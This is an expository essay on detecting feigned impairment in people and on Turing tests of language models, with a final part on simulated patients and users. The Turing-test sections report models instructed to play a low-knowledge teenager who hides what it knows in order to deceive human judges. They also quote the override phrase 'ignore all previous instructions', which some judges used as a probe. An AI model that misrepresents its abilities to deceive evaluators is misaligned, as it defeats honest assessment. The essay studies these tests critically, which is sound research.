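Other tests ask the person to choose between two answers. In *Assessment of feigned cognitive impairment in severe traumatic brain injury patients*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2016) showed people a black-and-white design for five seconds, waited another five, and asked which of two designs they had just seen. In half of the 24 items, the two designs were very similar.

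| Group | Easy items (of 12) | Hard items (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people doing their best | 12.0 | 11.9 | 23.9 |
| Patients with severe brain injury | 11.7 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| Healthy people faking | 8.2 | 4.0 | 12.2 |

Half of the patients had been unconscious for more than a week after their injury, and their average IQ was 75, but they got almost everything right. The fakers averaged about 12, which is what someone who had forgotten every design would get by guessing. The fakers evidently did not know how much memory survives a severe brain injury.

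The fakers, however, did better than chance on the easy items and worse than chance on the hard ones, where guessing would have given them 6 out of 12. They must often have recognized the right design and picked the other one, rather than guessing. A single person's score of 4 out of 12 would not show this, since someone who is guessing scores that low about 19 percent of the time, but a longer test can.

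### Scores below chance

Suppose a man says that he can remember nothing, and takes a memory test with 50 two-choice items. If he is telling the truth, he has to guess, and will get about 25 right. The probability that he gets 17 or fewer right is

P(17 or fewer) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + ... + C(50,17)] / 2^50 ≈ 0.016

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 50 answers are right, and 2^50 is the number of possible patterns of right and wrong answers. A man with no memory at all would therefore score this low only about 1.6 percent of the time.

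The man is more likely to have recognized some of the answers and avoided them. A guesser is as unlikely to get 17 right as 33, and Denney points out that a score below chance indicates as much ability as one equally far above it. If the man recognized k answers, deliberately got them all wrong and guessed the rest, he would average (50 − k)/2 correct. This equals 17 when k is 16, so he probably recognized about 16 answers, or more if he let himself get some right.

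Liu and colleagues mention a real case in which Binder and Pankratz showed a 53-year-old woman either a black pen or a yellow pencil, then asked her which it had been. She was right 37 times out of 100. Someone guessing would do that badly about 0.6 percent of the time. Denney has used a similar test with criminal defendants who claimed to have an intellectual disability, using questions based on intelligence tests. Some scored so far below chance that they demonstrated abilities well above the level of intellectual disability.

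A low score is normally weak evidence about ability because there are many ways to get one. But someone who scores far below chance on a two-choice test must know many of the answers, unless they were very unlucky. The 1.6 percent applies to a single test, and someone who guesses on ten such tests has about a 15 percent chance of scoring that low at least once.

### Who gets past the tests, and who fails them honestly

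Scores below chance are good evidence of faking, but they are rare. Williamson (2007), in *Neurocognitive impairment*, says that very few of the patients who fail performance validity tests score significantly below chance. Isler describes an experiment in which 54 percent of uninformed fakers, and 90 percent of those who knew more about what they were faking, scored at or above chance. A faker can avoid scoring significantly below chance by tossing a coin for each answer. Clinicians therefore usually set the cut-off well above chance, just below the scores of real patients, so that a person tossing a coin would fail badly.

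Higher cut-offs catch more fakers, but advice can help fakers get past them. Rüsseler, Brett and colleagues (2008), in *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment*, gave healthy volunteers a two-choice picture test with 100 items. Some received no help in faking a brain injury, and some got a description of its symptoms. A third group got the description and was also told that tests that look easy probably are, that people with brain injuries perform consistently, and that it is a mistake to do too badly. Of the two kinds of help, only the advice about tests made a difference.

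| Correct answers needed to pass | Real patients who failed | Fakers caught, no test advice | Fakers caught, with test advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0% | 28.8% | 9.7% |
| 95 | 10% | 62.7% | 42% |
| 98 | 27% | 88.1% | 67.7% |

The real patients, most of whom had severe head injuries, averaged 97.8. The fakers who had been given advice about the test averaged 93.7, which leaves little room for a cut-off between the two groups. Such advice is easy to get. Rüsseler and colleagues cite a survey in which 48 percent of American lawyers thought they should tell clients about psychological tests.

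Some genuine patients fail as well. The Test of Memory Malingering, which uses line drawings, rarely misclassifies people with head injuries, but Denney cites a study in which 76 percent of patients with dementia failed it. The test really is hard for these patients, so the claim that impaired people pass has to be checked separately for each kind of impairment, by testing patients who have it.

Failing a performance validity test also doesn't show that a person meant to deceive. Williamson's group found that about half of patients with psychogenic seizures, which look like epilepsy but have psychological causes, fail these tests, and thought it unlikely that most of them were malingering. Denney reports that most specialists accept a score below chance as a sign of deliberate faking in people who are suing for damages, but that some think the process could be unconscious. Whether it is deliberate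 or unconscious, the person has more ability than they showed.

Clinicians do not always make good use of these tests. When Trueblood and Binder gave psychologists the scores from two-choice tests, they became more confident but not more accurate. Niesten and colleagues gave 42 psychologists and psychiatrists the case of an asylum seeker with a criminal record who had passed two validity tests, which should have reduced suspicion. The clinicians' suspicion stayed around 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. That score is hard to interpret because it averages how likely they thought faking was with how confident they felt, so a clinician who was certain that the man was honest would also score 50. Their reporting decisions are clearer. Averaged over the stages of the experiment, 48 percent of the forensic psychologists and 25 percent of the other clinicians would have mentioned possible faking in their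 report.

### A pattern that a faker would not guess

Anyone can do badly on a test, so the amount of impairment is easy to imitate. It is harder to make the same mistakes as someone who has the condition. A good test therefore measures a pattern of errors that the condition produces and a faker would not guess.

One such pattern is that honest people make more mistakes as the questions get harder. Fakers often fail to copy this, especially, according to Wasyliw and Cavanaugh, when the questions are not in order of difficulty. Isler describes how Gudjonsson and Shackleton measured it in 1986 with Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual puzzles. It has five sets of 12 puzzles, from the easiest (A) to the hardest (E). They calculated

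(2A + B) − (D + 2E)

where each letter is the number of right answers in that set. Suppose an honest man gets 11, 8, 6, 4 and 1 right, and a faker who fails puzzles here and there gets 7, 6, 6, 6 and 5. Both have a total of 30. But the formula gives 24 for the honest man and only 4 for the faker, because the faker missed easy puzzles and solved hard ones. In the original study, which included soldiers answering both honestly and dishonestly, this method caught 82.8 percent of the fakers and cleared 95.1 percent of the honest people.

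The actors who feigned PTSD also took a test of this kind, in which a person sees words and names the color of the ink. People with PTSD tend to respond more slowly when a word relates to their trauma. The actors slowed down for all kinds of words, without the extra delay for those related to trauma. The test included only six actors and six patients, so a larger study is needed, but it shows how a person can imitate the general effect of a condition and miss the detail.

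Having a condition may not teach people the pattern either. *Head injury and the ability to feign neuropsychological deficits* (2004) compared 46 people who had had a moderate to severe head injury with 46 who had not, and found no sign that the injured people were better at faking. Although they knew what it was like to forget things, they probably didn't know which questions other injured people usually get right.

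## Turing tests of language models, 2024 to 2026

Healthy people can fake a poor memory because it is easy to perform below one's ability. A language model can also perform below its ability when instructed to play a person who knows little and says little. In the best-known Turing tests of recent years, the models that passed had such instructions and did much worse without them. Newer models have since surpassed every model in these experiments, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now, but they are still good evidence about what the test measures.

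### Two-party tests of GPT-4

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a two-party test that anyone could join online, and tried many prompts for OpenAI's model GPT-4. They followed it with a controlled experiment in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024). They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each judge had one conversation of up to five minutes. The table shows the share of judges who took each player for a person.

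| Player | 2023, public test | 2024, Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 49.7% (best prompt) | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 50% |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% |

The score of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, rose from ELIZA's level to almost GPT-4's. In 2024 both models had a persona prompt adapted from the one that had worked best for GPT-4. It described a young, sassy person who makes spelling mistakes, is "not very knowledgeable about stuff" and is "pretty bad at math". ELIZA's score did not change, so the new judges were probably no easier to fool, and the prompt is the most likely reason for the rise. The GPT-3.5 tested in 2024 may also have been a later release. With the same persona, the two models' scores did not differ significantly, although GPT-4 was much better at most tasks.

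Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because judges took it for human 54 percent of the time, which did not differ significantly from 50 percent. But the judges took real people for human significantly more often, 67 percent of the time, so they could tell GPT-4 from people, though not well. Their sensitivity (d′) was z(0.67) − z(0.54) ≈ 0.34. Equally sensitive judges in a three-party test would have picked the person about 59 percent of the time.

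### The three-party test

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, had each judge question a person and a program side by side. They ran the experiment first with 126 psychology students at their university and then with 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as a judge and four as the human player. The judge wrote first, messages were limited to 300 characters, and the software delayed the programs' replies to imitate reading and typing. After at most five minutes, the judge had to say which of the two was human.

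There were 1,023 games. A typical conversation lasted 4.2 minutes and contained eight messages, so the judge saw only about four replies from each player. The win rates were as follows.

| Program | Character | Students | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Teenager | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Teenager | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | None set | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | None set | 28% | 42% | 36% |
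| ELIZA | Therapist | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | None set | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played the teenager, judges picked it as the human over the real person 73 percent of the time. This is a stronger result than a score near 50 percent, which judges could produce by guessing. But it also means that GPT-4.5 was not indistinguishable from a person. Judges could, in a sense, tell the two apart, since reversing every verdict would have made them right 73 percent of the time.

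The result for LLaMa, a model from Meta, is closer to what people usually mean by a pass. But its 56 percent averages two different results, much as the combined figure for PARRY's strong and weak versions did. Judges recruited through Prolific picked LLaMa as the human more often than the real person, while student judges picked the person slightly more often. Even the combined figure would narrowly miss a 10-point equivalence margin around 50 percent, because its 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 51 to 61 percent.

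A five-minute limit may be too short, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 205 people from Prolific, in which all 396 games lasted 15 minutes. The typical conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 percent of its games, LLaMa 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent.

The models passed again, but the extra time may have helped the judges a little. Among Prolific judges, LLaMa's win rate was 9 points lower than in the five-minute games and ELIZA's was 11 points lower, though either drop alone could be luck.

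### The teenager

The preprint *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) prints the persona prompt in full. The model must play a 19-year-old who likes internet culture and video games, is a bit nerdy and introverted, and does not try very hard to convince anyone. The prompt includes the line "You do not have expansive world knowledge, and don't pretend to." Most replies should be under five words, with no apostrophes and no period at the end. The teenager uses some slang, speaks only American English, and sometimes asks a question back.

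Jones and Bergen chose the persona prompt after trying five prompts and seven models on visitors to their website. In the prompt without a character, they still told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave it the rules, recent news, and facts that the other players would know, such as how much Prolific was paying them. So GPT-4.5 had instructions for the task in both conditions, and the persona prompt added a character and a way of writing.

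This character hides strengths that would give a good model away, since judges expect an AI to be polite, thorough and well informed. It also excuses weaknesses. A four-word reply leaves little room for mistakes, someone without much general knowledge can say "idk" to a hard question, and someone who isn't trying to convince anyone can ignore a challenge. Eugene Goostman's age and poor English had also excused its weaknesses. GPT-4.5 probably benefited mostly from hiding its strengths, because it could have answered nearly all of the judges' questions. But a judge who sees "idk" cannot tell whether the player is hiding an answer or doesn't have one.

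The Finnish-language test in *Cultural Competence in Context* also used an undemanding character. The researchers had the model, GPT-5.2, write its own persona prompt so that the result would depend less on their skill at prompting. The prompt describes an ordinary student or worker aged 18 to 35 and states that the aim is not to appear intelligent or helpful. It recommends short answers and allows the character to forget details, answer evasively and be inconsistent. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answer.

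### What the judges asked

Turing expected questions about poetry, arithmetic and chess. Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' questions into categories, and a single game could fall into several.

| What the judge did | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Made small talk, for example about the player's day or job | 61% |
| Asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences | 50% |
| Asked directly whether the player was human | 19% |
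| Asked about the player's surroundings, such as the weather | 13% |
| Tested knowledge or reasoning, including current events | 12% |

Judges were right most often when they typed something strange, such as random letters, or tried a standard trick for making a model disobey its instructions, such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few judges tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can describe feelings like being in love because people have written so much about them. In the 2024 two-party test, judges who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78 percent of the time. These results do not prove that the questions themselves helped, because the judges who thought of them may have been better judges anyway.

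When judges explained their verdicts, 27 percent of the reasons concerned the style of writing, such as a typing error, and 23 percent concerned the flow of the conversation. Verdicts were correct most often when judges cited how a player handled questions, for instance by always asking one back, or a player's lack of knowledge. One judge chose a player as the human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know".

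Ignorance thus counted in a player's favor, because these judges assumed that a machine would know the answer. In Turing's game, a witness showed they were human partly by being able to do things, and a machine that could not do them would lose. The judges' assumption is sensible for modern language models, but a test in which not knowing looks human can't measure knowledge well.

ELIZA sometimes won for the same reason. One judge who chose it with 100 percent confidence called it a "typical confused person". Another said it was not helping, "which AI doesn't know how to do", and a third did not think an AI would be so rude. These judges noticed ELIZA's faults, but they expected an AI to be fluent and helpful, so they took the faults as signs of a person. Psychiatrists may have made a similar mistake about RANDOM-PARRY if they expected a computer to be logical.

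### Scores that do not follow ability

Cronbach and Meehl advised comparing groups that ought to differ, and this experiment does. GPT-4o can explain a theorem, translate a letter and write a working program, whereas ELIZA matches keywords. If the judges' verdicts measured anything like general ability, GPT-4o should have won far more often than ELIZA, but it won 21 percent of its games and ELIZA won 23 percent. GPT-4.5 without a character won 36 percent, which was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group of judges.

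Prompting GPT-4.5 to play a teenager raised its win rate from 36 to 73 percent without improving the ability the test is meant to measure.

GPT-4o seems to have been just as sensitive to its instructions. The published version of the 2024 study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), adds a two-party test that used the sassy young person prompt. Undergraduates judged GPT-4 to be human 77 percent of the time and real people to be human 71 percent of the time. Under the bell-curve model, those figures correspond to a three-party win rate of about 55 percent. GPT-4o won only 21 percent of the time in the actual three-party test, where it had no persona. The tests had different judges, so the comparison is rough, but a gap of more than 30 points is hard to explain without the difference in prompts.

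The model does matter to some extent. When GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were given the same teenage persona, the same judges judged GPT-4.5 to be human clearly more often. It may have understood the conversations better, or it may just have been better at writing like a teenager. The verdicts can't be used to tell which, so they lack discriminant validity as a measure of understanding.

### Jones and Bergen's defense

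Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of humanlikeness. They think it provides some evidence about intelligence, alongside other kinds of evidence, but do not claim that it measures intelligence directly. They also reject, with several good arguments, the suggestion that the models passed only by superficial tricks.

They included ELIZA to check that the judges could recognize a machine. Both groups of judges identified it significantly more often than chance, and in the 15-minute games they were right 83 percent of the time. No psychiatrist who judged PARRY in the 1970s passed a check like this. Weak judges therefore cannot fully explain the models' success. With the persona prompt, the language models also beat ELIZA's score in all three studies by more than luck could explain. Dividing GPT-4.5's win rate by ELIZA's gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.2 for a single judge's vote,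 while the same calculation for PARRY and its random version gives 0.96.

They also point out that in a three-party test the machine competes against a real person in every game. In the preprint they wrote that it must appear more human than "each real person", which was too strong, and they changed this to "half of the real people" in the final text. They conclude that a model might fail for superficial reasons but cannot succeed by tricks alone. This is a serious argument, because the real person gives the judge better answers, if better answers are possible.

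They also don't think that needing a prompt takes credit away from the model. ELIZA, too, depended on instructions that a person had written. Without a prompt, a language model would fail simply because it would admit to being an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave like the teenager without a prompt. Following the prompt also takes ability. GPT-4.5 had to work out from a short description what such a person would say to a stranger about anything the stranger brought up, whereas ELIZA could not have used such a description at all.

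### The baseline that is missing

The check with ELIZA shows that judges could recognize the program, which ran its 1960s therapist script. In a chat between strangers, even a human who answered every remark with a therapist's question would seem odd. ELIZA may therefore have scored low because it had much less ability than the successful models, or because it played a character that did not suit the occasion.

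| | None set | Therapist | Teenager |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 38% | | 56% |
| Keyword program | | 23% | not tested |

Researchers could estimate the false-pass rate for this target by running the untested combination. A suitable program would type in lower case, keep its replies to about five words, and recognize common questions about age, job, hometown, hobbies and the weather. For anything else, it would choose from a list of replies like "lol fair" and "idk tbh", and occasionally ask a question back. It would need no more understanding than ELIZA had. RANDOM-PARRY, a baseline of this kind with a stock of paranoid sentences, did as well as PARRY.

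The persona prompt added 18 percentage points to LLaMa's win rate and 37 to GPT-4.5's. If playing the teenager added as much to ELIZA's 23 percent, a keyword program would win between 41 and 60 percent of its games. This range only illustrates how much is unknown, since a language model can use a character more flexibly than a list of replies can.

The length of the conversations gives another indication. If nine in ten of the program's replies were acceptable, it would get through four replies without a bad one about 66 percent of the time, and through the 11 replies of a typical 15-minute conversation about 31 percent of the time. Even without a bad reply, it would still have to seem more human than its rival.

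The program might well lose, because judges who paid attention to how a player handled questions were right more often than most, and it would handle any unusual question badly. A score of 25 or 30 percent would support Jones and Bergen's view that the language models succeeded by doing something nontrivial. A score near 50 percent would show that very little ability is enough to pass as this teenager in front of these judges. Jones and Bergen conceded in 2024 that a critic could always ask for a more challenging baseline than ELIZA, but this request is for one specific program, with the same character as the models, and building it would take far less work than the rest of the experiment.

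### How much the human players showed

Competing against a real person makes the test harder only to the extent that the person does something the machine cannot. The human players could presumably cook, plan a holiday and explain their jobs, but they had little chance to show this in four replies to questions about their day. GPT-4.5 therefore had to match only a small part of what they could do.

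A program can also win a direct comparison by using a trick that its human rival does not use. If a judge believes that people make typing errors and machines do not, a person who types carefully will lose to a program that leaves out apostrophes, even though the judge can compare the two directly. The human players from Prolific were 39 years old on average, so GPT-4.5 was not imitating them. It was closer to what the judges expected of a person, or further from what they expected of an AI.

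Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They write that the test measures how well a player fits the judge's idea of a human, and that people might have done as well as the model "if they too had been instructed to role-play" as a teenager who uses slang. Such an instruction would presumably not make people more intelligent, so if it would have raised their scores, the scores depend heavily on something other than intelligence, whether the player is a person or a machine.

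The students may have been harder to fool because they could ask about campus slang and places to eat, which a fellow student would know about and a program might not. But they also did better against ELIZA, and with nearly every kind of question, so they may have been better judges in general. They still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student 69 percent of the time.

### Differences that the judges missed

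If the human players showed little, perhaps nothing in the conversations distinguished them from the models. *Inverse Turing Bench* makes it possible to check this, using 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. The best automated judge was GPTZero, a commercial detector that measures how predictable the wording is.

| Judge | Correct overall | Against models with no character | Against models playing the teenager |
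|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 89% | about the same as with the teenager | about the same as with no character |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| The live human judges | 55% | 69% | 40% |

The people therefore missed a real difference. The teenage persona also hid it from two much newer language models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which judge by what the players say and how they react. GPTZero, which doesn't rely on understanding the conversation, still detected it. The pattern was reversed for ELIZA, which both language models identified every time. GPTZero, which checks for patterns typical of language models, was right only 59 percent of the time.

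Readers do not always have this advantage over live judges. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) reports two experiments using transcripts of an earlier two-party test. A new group of people judged the transcripts in a displaced test, and language models judged them in an inverted test. Both the readers and the AI judges were less accurate than the original live judges, and overall they did worse than chance. The readers may have done worse because they couldn't ask questions, but they were also a separate group of people, which could explain part of the gap.

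The readers judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human more often than they did the real people. So they did notice a difference, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it, as the judges in the three-party test did with the teenager.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated the two reasons for a pass in a more controlled way. They collected people's and a model's written answers to short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings. Each of 3,824 online judges read one story with an answer from each source and had to pick out either the human's or the AI's. A simple statistical formula using 12 features, such as length, typing errors and punctuation, identified the source 98 percent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 percent for GPT-5.

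People did much worse than the formula, especially with GPT-5. Their sensitivity corresponds to roughly 65 percent correct when they had to find the AI's answer and 55 percent when they had to find the person's. They still relied on length because GPT-4 had written longer answers than people, but GPT-5 did not. The useful clues were GPT-5's denser punctuation and lack of typing errors. As a judge, GPT-5 used these clues well and was far more accurate than the human judges.

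The researchers kept only answers that explained the story correctly, so no judge could identify the machine by spotting a misunderstanding. A judge who learned to check punctuation would catch GPT-5 most of the time, but would learn nothing about whether it understands irony. Better judges can therefore make the test better at detecting machines without making it a better measure of ability. When a capable model fails because of its punctuation, the result is as misleading about ability as when an incapable model passes because of its slang.

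### Longer games and better judges

There is little evidence on whether experts would do better. Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to test judges who have expertise in AI or psychology, are rewarded for correct answers, or practice with feedback. Their Prolific judges were paid to take part, but not for being right. Judges in the three-party test did not learn the result after each round, so they had little chance to correct a mistaken idea of how an AI writes.

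The indirect evidence is mixed. In the 2023 public test, judges who knew more about language models and had played more games were more accurate. In the 2024 test and the three-party tests, knowledge made no consistent difference. In the five-minute study, judges recruited through Prolific improved over their rounds, but the students did not. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who often used chatbots were better at finding GPT-5's answer, but no better at finding the human's. Jones and Bergen also mention two three-party tests of older models in which judges identified the machine more than 90 percent of the time, so language models do not always pass three-party tests.

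The Finnish test had no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. But the judges asked only about five questions each, so they had more time to think without seeing much more behavior. They knew Finnish well, but their most common mistake was to misjudge how well a model could use the everyday spoken language, which differs a good deal from the written one. Judges cited spoken Finnish as a sign of a human 23 times, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times.

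*Cultural Competence in Context* summarizes a 2025 test with rock climbers in which knowledge of the target was more useful. The model's answers got the facts and slang of climbing right but were unconvincing about fear on a rock face and the discipline of training, which climbers know from experience.

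## Simulated patients, users and students, and when limited ability is hard to imitate

Like rock climbers, people with limited ability can be hard to imitate without detailed knowledge of them. A nine-year-old who has misunderstood subtraction makes particular mistakes, and an imitator that doesn't know the misunderstanding will make different ones. The students who feigned ADHD also got the impairment wrong, because they did worse than real patients. An impaired person is therefore easy to imitate only if the judges accept any kind of impairment.

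Clinicians now train with simulated patients, developers test chatbots with simulated customers, and tutors train with simulated pupils. These simulations are useful only if they make mistakes in roughly the ways real people do.

### Clinical notes and heart tracings

Peng, Yang and colleagues at the University of Florida trained a language model, GatorTronGPT, partly on 82 billion words of hospital notes (*A study of generative large language model for medical research and healthcare*, 2023). Two physicians read 60 paragraphs, half from real notes and half from the model, and labelled each as human or AI. They were right 49.2 percent of the time.

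The researchers declared a pass because the physicians labelled more than 30 percent of the model's paragraphs as human, a threshold others drew from Turing's forecast. The result far exceeded that threshold. The physicians labelled 63 percent of the model's paragraphs and 62 percent of the real ones as human, so their d′ was about zero. If their 120 judgments were independent, the 90 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from about 42 to 57 percent, which is within a 10-point equivalence margin. However, two physicians are a very small sample.

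The pass is good evidence that the model can write text that looks like a clinical note. It does not show that the model could write a correct note about a patient, because its paragraphs were not about real patients. A program that copied old notes from the hospital's files would have done just as well. In one paragraph that both physicians thought was written by a human, a single examination found both a small hiatal hernia and a moderate-sized one. This is probably a contradiction, but only someone with the patient's file could have checked. Both physicians did recognize as machine-written a list of diagnoses that put several heart drugs under bipolar disorder, because they could see that mistake from the text alone.

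Peng and colleagues have better evidence that the synthetic notes are useful. A program they trained on the model's notes was slightly better at finding medical problems and treatments in real notes than one they trained mainly on real notes.

Heart disease gives an imitator a more exact target, because each disease changes the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, in its own way. In *MedalCare-XL*, Gillette, Gsell and colleagues (2023) calculated 16,900 ECGs from physical models of healthy and diseased hearts. They mixed some of these with real recordings and asked clinicians to tell the two apart and, for the diseased hearts, to give a diagnosis.

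| | Healthy hearts | Diseased hearts |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6 clinicians | 2 cardiologists |
| Told real from simulated | 77% | 83% |
| Correct diagnosis, real ECGs | not asked | 62% |
| Correct diagnosis, simulated ECGs | not asked | 39% |

The simulated ECGs did not pass, and disease did not make them harder to detect. The judges did slightly better with diseased hearts than with healthy ones, although different people judged the two sets and the gap could be due to chance. Clinicians also noticed clues unrelated to disease, such as simulated tracings lacking the electrical noise of a real recording.

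The diagnoses are more informative about the simulated diseases. The cardiologists often mistook simulated bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's wiring, for a heart attack, so these ECGs looked abnormal but not in the way intended. But they diagnosed simulated heart attacks more accurately than real ones. Gillette and colleagues suggest that the simulated heart attacks may have been too simple, which would make them easier to recognize.

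### Language models as patients

Researchers who simulate patients with language models usually ask clinicians whether the patient is believable, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) had versions of GPT play patients with a chronic cough or diabetes. Three physicians on the research team rated 60 conversations. The average authenticity rating was 4.7 out of 6, where 6 meant the dialogue could have come from a human patient.

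The physicians most often complained that the patient was long-winded or used unusual words, in 52 percent of their ratings. They also complained that it was too agreeable, in 31 percent, and that it did not seem to mind when the clinician performed badly, in 18 percent. The researchers did not include real patients. They included an older model, GPT-3.5, which scored lower than GPT-4 but is far too capable to serve as a trivial baseline.

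Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions*, asked 16 mental health professionals to hold therapy sessions with two GPT-4 clients, Alice, who had anxiety, and Luke, who had depression. Therapists found Alice's story coherent and convincing for someone with anxiety in 14 of 15 sessions, but found her too robotic in 11 of the 15. One therapist called a client repetitive but added that this might not matter, since people with depression or anxiety can be repetitive too. Psychiatrists had excused PARRY's odd replies in much the same way.

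This study did use real clients, though the therapists did not have to tell them from the chatbots. The researchers counted certain kinds of words in 89 real therapy chats and compared the counts with those from the simulated sessions. Alice used more words for negative emotions than real clients with anxiety, and fewer words such as "no" and "not". Alice also went along with therapists' suggestions, which real clients sometimes refused. Ten of the 17 comparisons showed no significant difference, but the study had too few sessions to detect any but large differences.

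Depression allows a stricter check, because clinicians score its severity on a standard scale. *Voice-Enabled Virtual Patients for Interactive Training in Standardized Clinical Assessment* (Bossio Botero, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) tested four spoken virtual patients with target scores between 14 and 39 on a scale from 0 to 60. Five experienced raters interviewed all four. They found the speech natural in 19 of the 20 interviews and agreed closely on how ill each patient was. But their scores missed the targets by 5.8 points on average, mostly because the patients seemed too ill. An error that large could move a real patient into a different severity category.

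The raters nevertheless agreed after every interview that the patient's behavior matched its profile. By then they had seen the target scores, which may have inclined them to see a match.

None of the three studies included a trivial baseline. For the depression interviews, the baseline could be a program that reads out the written description of each symptom when the interviewer asks about it. Raters would probably find this program unnatural, but they might score its depression severity more accurately than the language model's. If so, the program would rank below the language model on naturalness and above it on the accuracy of severity scores.

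### Simulated users who do too well

The best evidence that a believable simulation can be inaccurate comes from giving people and simulated people the same task. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant read a description of an illness as if it were their own, chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three of the four groups had to consult a language model. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant.

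| | Right course of action | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Language models given the full description | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated users consulting the models | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People consulting the models | under 44.2% | under 34.5% |

The researchers read 30 of the human conversations to see what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the person's first message left out information that the model needed. People also overlooked good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73 percent of conversations, about twice as often as people named one in their answers.

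The prompt described the simulated user as having no medical knowledge. But people without medical knowledge don't know which symptoms are worth mentioning or which of several suggestions to believe. A language model can follow the prompt by using simple words and still make these choices well, because the prompt does not remove its medical knowledge. This probably explains much of the gap.

The simulated users were also poor at predicting which of the ten illnesses people would find difficult. For the course of action, the regression coefficients were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20, depending on which model the users consulted. A coefficient of 0.33 means that if simulated users scored 30 points higher on one case than on another, real people would score about 10 points higher. For naming conditions, the coefficients were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores were useless as predictions.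 These figures are all imprecise because each comes from only ten cases.

The coefficients were low partly because the simulated users were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of illness and model, either all ten simulated users chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real people disagreed with one another, so their scores varied less from case to case. Scores that jump between 0 and 100 would give a coefficient below 1 even if they ranked the cases correctly.

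The human participants were also acting out illnesses they did not have, and people who are really ill might behave differently. The models in the experiment date from 2024, and newer ones may give better help. But the simulated and human users consulted the same models, so the models' age does not explain the difference between the two groups of users.

Software developers have a similar problem when they use simulated customers to test AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as changing a booking. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and uniform in style, and lacked the frustration and vagueness of real ones, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

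Simulated users can also make agents look less capable than they are with people. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents never succeeded on the hardest tasks with simulated users, but they succeeded 31 percent of the time with people in the United States. On a group of moderately difficult tasks, they succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated users and only 39 percent with people. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct both errors.

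### Two ways to get subtraction wrong

Suppose that two pupils each get one of these four problems right.

| Problem | Right answer | First pupil | Second pupil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 182 − 125 | 57 | 63 | 59 |
| 64 − 38 | 26 | 34 | 26 |
| 503 − 217 | 286 | 314 | 276 |
| 79 − 46 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

The first pupil always takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) uses this error as an example. In 182 − 125, it gives 5 − 2 = 3 in the ones column, 8 − 2 = 6 in the tens column and nothing in the hundreds column, so the pupil writes 63. The pupil gets 79 − 46 right because that problem needs no borrowing. The second pupil knows how to subtract but makes random slips.

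A judge who saw only the answer 63 or only the answer 59 could not tell which kind of pupil had written it. With all four answers, the judge can work out the first pupil's rule and predict the next mistake, but nobody can predict what the second pupil will write. Given 431 − 156, the first pupil will write 325 instead of the correct 275.

To imitate the first pupil, a program has to give the same wrong answer the pupil would give whenever a problem needs borrowing, and the right answer whenever it doesn't. If it chose at random from 20 believable wrong answers for each borrowing problem, it would match all three of the pupil's mistakes about once in 8,000 attempts. It would match the pupil's total score far more often, so comparing scores would not expose it. A teacher who practiced on such a program would get no chance to work out that the pupil doesn't know how to borrow.

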